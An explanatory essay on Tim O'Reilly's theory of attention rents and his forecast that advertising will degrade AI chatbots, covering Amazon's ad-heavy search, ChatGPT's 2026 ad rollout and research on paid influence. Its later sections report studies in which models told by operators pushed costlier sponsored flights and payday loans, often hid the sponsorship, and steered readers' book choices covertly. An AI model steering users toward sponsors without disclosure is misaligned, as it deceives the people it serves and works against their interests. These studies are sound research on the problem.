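# Tim O'Reilly on advertising incentives and the decline of AI chatbots

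## Attention rents: the theory behind the warning

Tim O'Reilly is the founder and chief executive of O'Reilly Media, a technical book publisher and online learning company. He popularized the terms "open source" and "Web 2.0", and he and the economist Ilan Strauss co-direct the AI Disclosures Project, which studies what AI companies should reveal about how they run their products. O'Reilly argues that AI assistants such as ChatGPT face the same financial pressures that led search engines, online shops and social networks to work against their users' interests. ChatGPT began to carry advertisements in 2026, so his prediction can now be compared with events. It draws on an earlier theory that he developed with Strauss and Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London. Most of their evidence comes from Amazon.

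### Economic rent and its two kinds

Economic rent is income above what a competitive market would pay, gained through unequal ownership, information or power. *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* (O'Reilly, 2024) uses drug patents as an example. A patent keeps rivals out, so the manufacturer can charge a high price. When the patent expires, generic versions bring the price down, and the size of the drop is a measure of the rent. If a pill sells for $10 under patent and $2 afterwards, $8 of the old price was rent.

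Economists have long disagreed about whether rent is a bad thing. Smith, Ricardo and Mill lived among landowners who took much of what their tenants grew, and they regarded rent as a lasting cause of inequality. Many twentieth-century economists saw it as a temporary reward that competition erodes, and Joseph Schumpeter pointed out that an innovator earns unusual profits until others catch up. O'Reilly accepts both views and applies them to different stages in a company's life. He uses "rising tide rent" for the high profits of an innovator whose product also makes users and suppliers better off, and "robber baron rent" for profits that a powerful company extracts from users and suppliers without creating matching value.

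Companies start extracting rents when growth slows. While a market is expanding, the leading company can take an outsized share of the profits and still leave everyone else with more than before. Once the market fills up, new users no longer supply the growth investors have already paid for, and employees who hold much of their pay in stock options lose money too. The company can keep profits rising by inventing something new or by taking more from the people it already serves. O'Reilly puts this turn in the early 2010s. The share of American adults online rose from about 60% in 2000 to nearly 80% in 2011, then levelled off at 83% in 2013 and 2014. Eventually, in his account, the decline of the old products lets new competitors in, and the cycle starts again.

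The timing fits Google better than Amazon. Google's advertisements began to crowd its search results around 2011, but Amazon launched its marketplace advertising business in 2016, well after the plateau. One simpler explanation is that Amazon found a very profitable line of business and expanded it, as it might have done in a growing market too. The cycle may also run differently under different laws. In *Attention Capitalism*, Newman (2026) objects to accounts that treat the move into digital attention markets as the inevitable result of market forces, and examines how property law and other general rules of trade have dealt with the exchange of attention.

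### How a platform earns rent from attention

O'Reilly's explanation of how a free search engine can take too much from its users begins with a 1971 talk by the political scientist Herbert Simon. Simon observed that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. In the discussion afterwards, he added that people would come to need machines to manage their attention.

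The early internet companies built those machines. Google looked at how websites linked to one another, which results people clicked, and whether they were satisfied or came back to try again. Amazon combined price, reviews, popularity and a customer's past purchases. Both produced lists of organic results, which are ranked by their estimated relevance to the user and not by payment. Users found that the top results were usually good and stopped checking further down, which was sensible because they relied on the machine to do that work for them.

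But if the platform puts a paid result where the best organic result used to be, many users will keep clicking there out of habit. They lose time or end up with a worse or more expensive product. Suppliers must now buy a position that they used to earn through quality and reputation. Algorithmic attention rent is the profit a platform makes by using its ranking and design to steer users' attention to what makes it money. One method is to sell the top places. Social networks rely more on recommending posts that keep people scrolling, which creates more room for advertisements. O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato published the theory in *Data & Policy*, a peer-reviewed journal from Cambridge University Press.

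In a set of reflections for the Rockefeller Foundation, O'Reilly argues that what platforms do wrong is misdirect their users' attention. He calls the more familiar complaint, that free services profit from their users' data, "the wrong argument". An online shop that kept no personal records could still sell the first place for the search "toaster" to the highest bidder. A privacy regulator would have no grounds to object, even though the shopper would be steered to the wrong toaster. Data matters to the theory because it helps platforms rank results well, which is how they earned users' trust.

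The theory also overlaps with enshittification, the writer Cory Doctorow’s word for a platform’s decline. In his account, a platform first treats users well, then worsens the service for them to please business customers, and finally squeezes both groups for the benefit of shareholders. Doctorow and O’Reilly have each taken up the other’s idea. The post *Big Tech’s "attention rents"* (Doctorow, 2023) has the subtitle "Enshittification comes out of the barrel of an algorithm", and O’Reilly used Doctorow’s word the following year for the platforms’ efforts to squeeze more out of existing customers. While Doctorow describes the stages of decline, O’Reilly explains the means, which is control over ranking, and when a company has reason to misuse it. They also differ over the order of harm. In Doctorow’s sequence, business customers do well for a time at the users’ expense. A sold search position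 hurts both at once, because the shopper sees a worse product and the merchant pays to be seen. O’Reilly adds that, more slowly, suppliers who earn less have less reason to produce good things, which hurts users again.

### The Amazon case

Amazon suits the theory because it shows paid and organic results on the same page, where outsiders can compare them. The best-known figure comes from Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Is Burying Organic Search Results*, which O'Reilly and his co-authors date to 2022. The research firm found that four of the first twenty products a shopper saw were organic results. A typical page opened with a brand advertisement showing a few products, followed by four sponsored products, the four organic results, four more sponsored products labeled "Highly rated", and a video advertisement.

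O'Reilly usually gives this as 16 ads to 4 organic results on a typical page, which is slightly stronger than the original. The count covers only the first twenty products on a much longer page. The sixteen may also include some items that nobody paid for directly, since Marketplace Pulse mentions editorial recommendations and Amazon's Choice picks among the things competing for the space. Neither point weakens the theory much, because few purchases happen beyond the first page and few shoppers reach even the bottom of it. The age of the count is a bigger problem when it is used to describe Amazon today.

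A page crowded with ads doesn't necessarily leave shoppers worse off, because the advertised products might be just as good. O'Reilly and colleagues at University College London tested this using the results of more than 2,000 Amazon searches. They took the three most-clicked products and estimated how far price, quality and screen position explained the clicks, with position adjusted for how prominently each item appeared. Both prominence and relevance predicted clicks, but users paid less attention to relevance and price in the five most prominent positions, four of which were typically ads. The most-clicked sponsored products were 17% more expensive than their organic counterparts, and Amazon's own algorithm ranked them about a third lower.

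On a $20 purchase, 17% comes to $3.40. This figure compares popular advertisements with popular organic results, so it is not a surcharge on everything Amazon sells, and shoppers can avoid it by scrolling past the advertisements. The second finding is more telling because the researchers used Amazon's own ranking, which weighs price, quality and popularity, instead of deciding for themselves what a good product was. They found that the advertised products fell short by that measure.

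Part of the gap could still have innocent explanations. The researchers did not assign products to positions at random, so a more expensive product may have merits that neither the price nor the ranking reflects. New products with few reviews rank low because they lack a history, and advertising gives them a chance to be seen. Shoppers are also less passive than the simplest version of the theory implies. On a large Indian shopping app, people were more likely to click on and buy the same product when it appeared as an organic listing than when it appeared as a sponsored one. Users therefore do discount advertisements, at least when they notice them, but the Amazon results suggest that they often do not discount them enough.

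Economists and competition lawyers have a more general reason for doubt. If Amazon's results get worse, customers can easily go elsewhere, so the fear of losing them should deter the company from letting that happen. *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* (Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato, 2024) disputes this doctrine, known by the slogan "competition is just a click away". Customers have a reason to leave only if they know that better results exist elsewhere, and people who use a ranking to avoid comparing products are unlikely to notice that it has got worse. The paper therefore proposes an information-based test, under which a platform is dominant when it can disregard much of what it knows about its products and sellers and still make a profit.

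Amazon's revenue illustrates the merchants' side of the theory. According to O'Reilly, online sales grew by 9% year over year in the last quarter of 2023, while fees from third-party sellers grew by 20% and advertising revenue by 27%. Amazon's revenue from merchants was growing faster than its sales of goods, as the theory would lead us to expect. But rising fees are weaker evidence than falling quality. Merchants also spend more on advertising when it brings them customers they would not otherwise have found, and the revenue figures cannot separate that spending from payment for placement they once got for free.

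O'Reilly and Strauss disagree somewhat on how to fix this. O'Reilly expects Amazon to lose its customers' trust eventually unless it "dials back the rents", and he puts some hope in new competitors. In his own talk, *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?*, Strauss (2024) thought more competition was unlikely to cure many online harms and leaned towards consumer protection. His position follows more directly from the theory, because a better rival has trouble winning users over if they cannot tell that a ranking has got worse.

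### Google and Meta

O'Reilly considers Google's case milder because a very large share of Google searches carry no advertisements. Someone who looks up a date or a spelling sees only organic results. The damage is concentrated in commercial searches, where a good local merchant may appear below many advertisements from internet sellers and national chains. Google's advertisements once appeared around the organic results in a different colour, but from about 2011 they took up more of the page and their labelling became harder to notice. An average across the whole search engine would obscure most of this, because it would combine the many searches that nobody wants to advertise on with the smaller number that make the money.

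The evidence from Meta is less clear. In internal documents, Meta called advertisements a tax on engagement, which suggests the company knew they made its products less attractive to use, much as O'Reilly describes. But Judge James Boasberg found no clear fall in the overall quality of Meta's apps when he ruled for the company in November 2025, in the US Federal Trade Commission's case over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

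Both can be true, because "degradation" may refer to either of two comparisons. Suppose that over a year, better recommendations make a feed worth ten points more to its users, and extra advertisements take away four. Users are then six points better off than last year, but four points worse off than they would be with the feed the company could have shown them. A finding about quality over time concerns the first comparison, while the theory of attention rents depends on the second. A rise in ad load, the share of what a user sees that is advertising, doesn't show whether users are worse off in either comparison.

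On Amazon, outsiders can approximate the second comparison because the page shows the organic ranking, which Strauss treats as the fixed standard against which products compete for attention. A social feed has no such standard. Its unpaid posts come from a system that the company may have tuned to keep people scrolling, so even a feed without advertisements would not show what users would have chosen. Time spent is not a reliable measure either, because it rises both when a feed gets better and when it gets more addictive. The most direct evidence would be the company's own experiments with lighter and heavier advertising. This is one reason O'Reilly wants companies to publish their operating metrics, the internal measures they use to manage their products.

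The theory can be reconciled with the Meta ruling by comparing Meta's product with a better one the company chose not to offer. But if any improving product can be called degraded on that basis, no improvement could count against the theory. Its supporters need to say what the better product would have been and how far the real one falls short. The Amazon study did that, but nothing comparable exists for Meta.

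### The lecture of November 2026

O'Reilly returned to the theory in a lecture at Johns Hopkins University, *What Happened to Silicon Valley?* (2026). He traced the industry's shift from serving customers to extracting value, and attributed it to shareholder capitalism, monopoly ambitions and hype. A short news summary of the lecture in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, *科技教父蒂姆·奧雷利示警 矽谷正從價值創造轉向價值萃取* (2026), mentions the two kinds of rent, Doctorow's term and the count of 16 to 4 on Amazon. O'Reilly contrasted that count with early Google, where only about 6% of search results carried advertisements.

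O'Reilly now emphasizes the stock market. He divides Silicon Valley into two economies, one in which companies profit by solving people's problems and another in which they are vehicles for bets on the future. According to a second report, 商傳媒's *曾引領創新的矽谷為何走樣？* (2026), he borrows the term "supermoney" for what happens when a company sells shares: the price comes to reflect decades of expected profit, and management has to keep that expectation alive. In early 2021 investors were paying about $600 for each dollar of Tesla's yearly earnings, $67 for Amazon's and $34 for Google's.

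This helps explain why a company that is already very profitable can't settle for what it has, which the earlier version said less about. But pressure from the stock market leaves much unexplained. In the same figures, Tesla faced by far the highest expectations of the three companies, and its business is selling cars. To collect attention rents, a company also needs a ranking that people trust enough not to check, and suppliers who depend on appearing in it.

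## Why O'Reilly expects chatbots to follow the same path

In April 2024, when ChatGPT carried no advertising, O'Reilly wrote that he did not think AI companies would be immune to the incentives that had turned the internet giants against their users and suppliers. He compared those incentives to the ones that led drug companies to promote opioids and oil companies to deny climate change. He attributed the problem to financial markets, which reward fast growth and punish slowdowns whoever is in charge, rather than to executives' moral failings. Google was known for its rule against doing evil, and Amazon presented itself as the most customer-centric company on the planet, yet both came to put advertisements ahead of their best results. On this view, the sincerity of an AI company's founders is poor evidence of how the company will treat people ten years later.

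The case for the forecast has five premises:

1. People now let AI assistants direct their attention and choices, as they once let search engines do.
2. AI companies must recover very large costs.
3. Investors and stock-based pay reward growth and punish any slowdown.
4. Once growth slows, taking more from existing users and suppliers is the easiest source of extra profit.
5. Users cannot easily notice when this happens, or leave if they do.

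O'Reilly made only some of these arguments himself. In his essay, he discusses attention, investors and the turn to extraction, and warns that abuses are hard to detect. The point about costs comes from a guest post in the newsletter he runs with Strauss. The point about leaving comes from *Differentiation and personality in AI models*, a 2026 essay in the same newsletter by someone who works at O'Reilly Media.

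### A candle and fourteen clicks

Rufus Rock, the lead author of the Amazon search study, thinks large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, could keep improving while the products built on them get worse. The guest post he led, *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?*, reverses the AI optimists' saying that today's models are the worst they will ever be.

Rock wanted a candle that smelled of something between a pine forest and an old bookshop. Amazon's search would have been useless for this, but ChatGPT recommended five candles from the description, and Rock bought one. ChatGPT could do this because it had learned from honest descriptions by people on Reddit, blogs and YouTube who had tried such products.

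Amazon's customers click 14 times on average before they buy something, and Rock points out that every click spent exploring is another chance to click on an ad. A search page offers more than 60 products, and about a quarter of the results on a full first page are ads. If a chatbot got shoppers to the right product in two clicks, and Amazon's advertising revenue of more than $60 billion fell in the same proportion, less than $9 billion would be left. The real loss would probably be smaller, since sellers would pay more to reach someone who is about to buy. Even so, a company in Amazon's position has a reason to hold back an assistant that works too well, or to find a way to charge for its recommendations.

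A chatbot company that needs money faces a similar temptation. Each place in a list of five recommendations is worth more to sellers than a place among sixty search results, and the shorter list leaves the shopper fewer alternatives to compare. OpenAI already describes ChatGPT to marketers as a place where people make decisions. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) says that ChatGPT helps users frame a decision, set criteria and understand the alternatives. This strongly supports the first premise, because OpenAI is well placed to know how people use its product, although it was also trying to sell marketers advertising space.

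Search may still be the wrong model for how chatbots will change. A search engine can sell the top place in its ranked list, but a conversation has no fixed top place. OpenAI also chooses ads partly from a user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads, which is closer to how a social network works. If Meta's feed is the better precedent, a decline in chatbots will be as hard for outsiders to measure as the decline at Meta was.

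Rock describes another threat, one that does not depend on the AI companies' finances. Merchants have begun to fill forums and review sites with machine-written text, hoping that chatbots will repeat it. The candle search could therefore get worse even if OpenAI never sold a recommendation.

### Advertising reaches ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its advertising plans on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, by the executive Fidji Simo. Ads would appear on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription, but not on the Plus, Pro, Business or Enterprise tiers. The company set out five principles. Advertising must serve its mission of wider access to AI, and it must not influence ChatGPT's answers. Advertisers do not see users' conversations. Users can turn off personalization, and OpenAI will always offer some way to avoid ads, including a paid tier.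 The company also says it does not optimize for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

The US test began on February 9. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes ads that are labelled, visually separate from the answer, and matched to the topic of the conversation. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. OpenAI excluded users it believed to be under 18 and kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. People on the free tier could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages each day.

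OpenAI's ad business then grew quickly. The company opened a self-service system for advertisers in May, and by August 11 it had launched ads in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, counted 63 countries with ads by September 24.

OpenAI has also changed how it chooses ads. In February, the company said that if several advertisers fitted a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. By the end of August, most campaigns used bids tied to clicks or to results such as sales. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system in which a language model infers what the user wants over several turns of conversation, runs an auction and places the ad. An auction can still take relevance into account, but it adds payment to a choice that OpenAI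 first described in terms of relevance alone.

On August 31, OpenAI said that its advertising had reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion, the amount it would bring in over a year at its recent pace. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on November 30. The $3 billion figure may be a seasonal peak.

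Advertising accounts for only roughly 4% of OpenAI's revenue, or 6% at the holiday peak. Total revenue was running at $50 billion a year in October, about $20 billion less than earlier reports had suggested, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Advertising is also behind schedule. In April, OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from ads during 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI notches 1 billion ad milestone*. Even if ads had earned at an annual rate of $1 billion from launch until August, $2 billion through the autumn and $3 billion throughout December, they would bring in only about $1.3 billion for the year. John Battelle, whose book *The Search* chronicled Google's rise, compared OpenAI's ad business with the early years of Google and Facebook. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook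 Growth*, concluded that OpenAI's story is different, though the company hopes to repeat their success.

OpenAI's rivals differ on advertising. Anthropic promises to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads. In *Claude is a space to think*, the company compares Claude to a notebook or a clean chalkboard, and says its only incentive when someone asks about running shoes or mortgages is to give a helpful answer. Anthropic also built a Super Bowl campaign around the promise, with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Microsoft put ads in its Copilot assistant well before OpenAI's test, as Forrester notes in *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*.

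Google has an advertising business to protect. It had a capable conversational model by 2021 but did not release it. *Differentiation and personality in AI models* attributes this to the threat that direct answers posed to search, which earned more than $160 billion a year. According to the essay, Google has been building chat into search since ChatGPT's success, while also defending search from chat. Google therefore has to work out how to keep its existing advertising, more than whether to bring advertising to AI.

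### Whether AI companies need the money

"No one knows how to make LLMs profitable," Rock writes, and investors are growing impatient for someone to find a way. OpenAI reportedly lost money even on its most expensive ChatGPT subscriptions. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025, spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing, and projected capital spending of $115 billion by 2029.

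Large costs are a weaker reason to sell advertising than they seem. Money already spent is gone whether or not a company sells ads, and a company seeking the highest possible profit would sell profitable ads even if its product had been cheap to build. Google and Meta had very profitable businesses when they increased their advertising. Future costs matter more, because a company that must keep raising money has to show investors a plausible source of future income. When the premise about costs refers to future costs, it is therefore part of the premise about investors.

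The main objection is that subscriptions and sales to businesses may bring in enough money without advertising. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that the company earned that $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and has no plan to sell ads. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash flow for the same period at $3.9 billion. He considers the company profitable despite an accounting loss of about $80 billion, which came from revaluing notes as the share price rose. This is serious evidence against Rock's claim, and shows that a leading AI company can cover its expenses without advertising, at least for a time. Rock had allowed, however, that Anthropic's business customers might make it profitable sooner than OpenAI.

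OpenAI cannot simply copy Anthropic, because many of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users pay nothing. Anthropic also faces some financial pressure. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, and notes that its growth slowed in the third quarter.

O'Reilly's point about investors applies even to companies that are profitable or privately held. Amazon was highly profitable when it filled its search results with ads, and O'Reilly includes venture capitalists who value a company for its next funding round. OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion is about 17 times its annualized revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect that revenue to grow a lot. Yet it was about $50 billion at the end of November, largely unchanged in two months and below the company's projections for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized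 in Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. OpenAI's advertising business doubled between August and the holidays. Growth that fast will attract attention inside a company whose other sales have stalled, even if the advertising business is still small.

Anthropic will face more direct pressure from the stock market once it is listed. Its founders keep control through a special class of share, which should make it easier for them to refuse advertising. But Mark Zuckerberg has the same kind of control over Meta, and its feeds still filled with ads. If Anthropic grows slowly for a long time as a public company and still carries no ads, that would be good evidence that O'Reilly underrates founders' freedom to choose.

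### Ads before consolidation

The timing of ChatGPT's ads does not fit O'Reilly's account of the cycle. In 2024 he wrote that AI companies were still in the early period, when the leader is whoever creates the most value, and that extraction begins "only later, after the market consolidates". ChatGPT's ads began in February 2026, before the market had consolidated. Two months earlier, OpenAI had declared a "code red" over concerns about ChatGPT's quality. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports that the directive of December 2, 2025 put the company's resources into improving ChatGPT and postponed advertising and other projects, including shopping and health agents. Competition delayed the ads by less than ten weeks.

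The ads in ChatGPT are either not extraction, as O'Reilly's own essay suggests, or a sign that extraction has come earlier than he expected. O'Reilly did not object to Google's early advertising, which he called a complementary stream of useful information beside the search results. He objected that it later became a substitute for them. An ad below a finished answer is still a complement if the answer would have been the same without it. The arrival of advertising in ChatGPT therefore creates the conditions in which his forecast could come true, but does not confirm it.

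OpenAI's defence is that ads pay for free access, and economic theory gives this some support. Ads that only cover the cost of serving free users produce no economic rent. At the holiday peak, advertising brought in money at a rate of about $3 a year per weekly user, compared with $96 for a year of Go. The figure for people who see ads is higher, because the billion weekly users include subscribers on ad-free tiers and people in countries without ads. It is still too low to count as exploiting users. Free users can also turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages, which shows them roughly what they get for seeing ads.

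The defence is weaker for Go, whose subscribers pay and still see ads. It also justifies some advertising but not any particular amount. Once ads cover the cost of the free service, every additional one is profit, and the pressure O'Reilly describes applies to those additional ads. Extraction would look like sponsored products moving up into the answer, or merchants paying for recommendations that ChatGPT used to give them on merit. OpenAI says it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users, and in its January announcement it imagined people asking questions about an advertiser's product inside the chat. That format might well be useful, but Rock expected something less welcome, a "curated handful of products" meant to keep people asking and engaging.

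There is also evidence that helping users can be more profitable than exploiting them. Rock offers Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, as a hopeful example. It reportedly brought Amazon $10 billion in additional sales, and customers who used it while shopping were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. If that is right, extraction is not always the easiest source of profit, and the fourth premise is too strong.

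However, the 60% figure is weak evidence of the assistant's effect because it compares people who chose to use the assistant with people who did not. Suppose that 40% of serious shoppers buy something and people who are only browsing never do. If 40 of every 100 people who use the assistant are serious shoppers, compared with 25 of every 100 who don't, then 16% of the first group and 10% of the second will buy. Users of the assistant would be 60% more likely to buy even if it had no effect. To measure its effect, Amazon would have to offer it to a random selection of customers and withhold it from the rest. The $10 billion figure is a better kind of measure because it is meant to include only extra sales, but Rock does not explain how Amazon calculated it.

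Even if the $10 billion sales figure is accurate, those sales are worth much less to Amazon than $10 billion in advertising, because Amazon keeps only part of what shoppers pay for goods, while advertising has high margins. Amazon still earns something when a customer finds the right product and buys it. A chatbot company paid for ad clicks earns nothing from the purchase itself, so its interests may differ more from the shopper's than Amazon's do.

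### Noticing and leaving

O'Reilly observes that economic abuses often hide in plain sight for years while researchers, regulators and whistleblowers struggle to prove them. He expects the problem to be worse with AI because so little of it can be inspected. Anyone can see and count labelled ads, but it is harder to detect an answer that leans slightly towards one product. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users have no access to the training data or the fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, so they cannot check whether someone has adjusted the answers to favour a product.

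In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed the ads. It did not publish the measures. One would expect these results whether the ads were harmless or people failed to notice a harm.

Users can leave a chatbot more easily than O'Reilly's comparison with the older platforms might suggest. *Differentiation and personality in AI models* calls the AI companies' defences against losing customers relatively weak. When Anthropic's model Fable became temporarily unavailable, many people started using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper also gives a first-hand account of making the same move in the middle of a project, after running out of Fable usage. Sol needed only a zip file with the data and a note on the current state of the work to carry on from where Fable had stopped.

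But the same author had become much more attached to Claude as a whole. Over many sessions, Claude had built up a memory of the author's work, and the author had learned how to get good results from it. Written instructions meant to let colleagues repeat some of this work did better with the author's own history than with anyone else's. The author had not even moved some tasks from a personal Claude account to a company one, because it was unclear how to transfer the necessary context. There is still no agreed standard format for moving such a history from one company's model to another's.

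This is one heavy user's experience. Someone who asks ChatGPT about candles twice a year has almost nothing to move and could switch easily. The obstacle for that person, as for Amazon's shoppers, is finding out that there is a reason to switch. Switching may become harder, though, as assistants store more about all their users, and ChatGPT already uses past chats to choose its ads. The same history that makes an assistant more useful can also make its user more valuable to advertisers and less willing to leave.

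## Paid influence and self-preferencing inside answers

OpenAI places ChatGPT's ads below the answer and promises that they will not influence it. Even if the company keeps that promise, commercial interests can affect answers in other ways. If a traveller asks an assistant for a quiet hotel in Lisbon under $200 a night, five kinds of influence could shape the reply.

| Influence | Who pays | Who decides | What the traveller sees |
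|---|---|---|---|
| A labelled ad beside the answer | A hotel pays the AI company | The company's ad system, separately from the answer | A marked box |
| A paid recommendation within the answer | A hotel or booking site pays whoever runs the assistant | The model, following the operator's instructions or its training | Advice that looks like any other, unless the answer mentions the payment |
| Self-preferencing, where the assistant favours its maker's own products | Nobody directly; the maker gains visits and ad sales | The maker, through its ranking and design | Often the maker's name on a link, but not the rivals it displaced |
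| A choice between partners' services | The partner may pay a commission, or nothing | The model, within the company's rules on which services it can call | The partner's name, but not the reason for the choice |
| Promotional text planted in the sources | A hotel pays a marketer; the AI company earns nothing | The model, by relying on the text | At most a link to the source, without the motive behind it |

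Evidence of one of these is not evidence of another. A hotel that fills travel forums with fake praise may get into ChatGPT's answers without OpenAI earning anything, and OpenAI could favour a partner without showing any ads.

Outsiders know most about the labelled ads. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, know of only one audit of ads in a working chatbot. It found that ChatGPT places ads below the generated text and separate from it, as OpenAI says it does. But an ad's position doesn't show whether the advertiser changed the answer above it.

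### When an operator asks a model to sell

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Princeton and the University of Washington tested what models do when the company running them has something to sell. They had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsoring airline's flight cost nearly twice as much. The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, encouraged it to favour the sponsors but did not require it to. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and picked the sponsors at random each time so that a model's preference for a particular airline would not distort the results.

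Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to customers whose occupations suggested wealth and 49% of the time to those who seemed poorer.

In another test, the customer asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but models that mentioned the sponsored flight failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus did not disclose it in 98% of cases, although it was one of the models least willing to recommend the expensive flight.

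The most worrying result concerned payday loans, short-term loans at very high cost. The system prompt told the models to promote the lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders to a customer in financial trouble more than 60% of the time, while the tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, almost never did.

These results show that an operator can get many models to promote sponsored options with a few sentences of instructions. The researchers wrote those instructions themselves, so the results are not evidence that OpenAI, Google or anyone else has done this. The conflict was also unusually clear in the flight test because the two options differed mainly in price. A real hotel search also involves location, noise and cancellation terms, so a model could favour a sponsor without recommending anything obviously worse.

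The exact percentages deserve some caution too. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated part of the study on twelve models and found three errors in their own set-up that had each moved a result by tens of percentage points. They also found that asking first for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This defence works only for users who think to ask, and only if the table includes the cheaper option.

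Operators can also instruct a model to protect the customer, but this does not always work. When Wu and colleagues told models to consider only the customer's interests, most became more favourable to the customer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly became less favourable, and often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A well-intentioned system prompt is therefore not enough to establish that a company's assistant is impartial.

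### Whether people notice

The flight study had no human buyers, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers for *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* and asked each to choose a book to receive after the study. They picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so a person choosing blindly would take a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest each talked to one of five recent models.

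| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

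The accuracy score is zero for anyone who noticed no steering, and most people noticed none. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. The labels made little difference to what people chose. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant with about 400 people in each group.

People chose sponsored books at the top of the search page hardly more often than chance would predict, although O'Reilly's theory of attention rents relies on people clicking what a platform puts at the top, as Amazon's shoppers do. People choosing a book they will own may look further down the page than people buying a toaster. The chatbot's wording had a large effect. The models praised the sponsored books, but the best predictor of a sponsored choice was how they treated the other books, adding caveats or describing them briefly and flatly. A traveller watching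 for excessive praise of one Lisbon hotel might miss a doubtful remark about each of its competitors.

The book study was a better test of whether a chatbot can steer people's choices than of whether the steering harms them. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the rest, and participants in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. In the flight study, the sponsored option was clearly worse for the customer, but nobody had to decide whether to buy it. Neither experiment shows how many people a chatbot could persuade to make a bad purchase with their own money.

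Before ChatGPT carried ads, researchers at the University of Michigan built a chatbot that worked product placements into its replies. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) described it in *GenAI Advertising*, later published as *Ads That Talk Back*. They tested it on 179 people using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, both now old models. About half of the participants whose replies carried a "Sponsored" link did not notice it. People rated GPT-4o's replies as more credible and helpful with unlabelled ads than without ads, and some mistook the advertisers' links for references. The chatbot also added a plug for the design tool Canva to one participant's cover letter. The study is a useful early warning, but its chatbot put an ad in every reply where one was even remotely relevant, far more often than a commercial service would need to.

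### Booking.com or Airbnb

O'Reilly's own example, which concerns partners, comes from *Missing Mechanisms for the Agentic Economy* (2026), an essay for his company's site O'Reilly Radar. He considers ChatGPT showing someone a widget, or small interactive panel, from Booking.com rather than Airbnb, and asks who made that choice and on what basis. He reports that OpenAI says commercial considerations are not a factor, which he finds "hard to take at face value".

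The marketing firm Goodie quotes OpenAI's head of advertising, David Dugan, on "answer independence", but that principle concerns ads. A hotel booking commission is a different kind of payment, so the specific denial O'Reilly reports is more relevant here than the general policy.

O'Reilly gives no evidence that the denial is false. His suspicion comes from what Google and Amazon did once they controlled what people saw. The widget could also have an innocent explanation. Booking.com might have been ahead of Airbnb in building a service that ChatGPT can call, or the traveller might have asked for a hotel when Airbnb was mainly offering apartments. Even a large imbalance would not prove the denial false. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three models to recommend skincare products with identical specifications, and the models chose well-known brands every time. That advantage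 disappeared when a competitor's rating was higher by less than a tenth of a star. A model can therefore send all its users to one company because of a slight preference, without payment.

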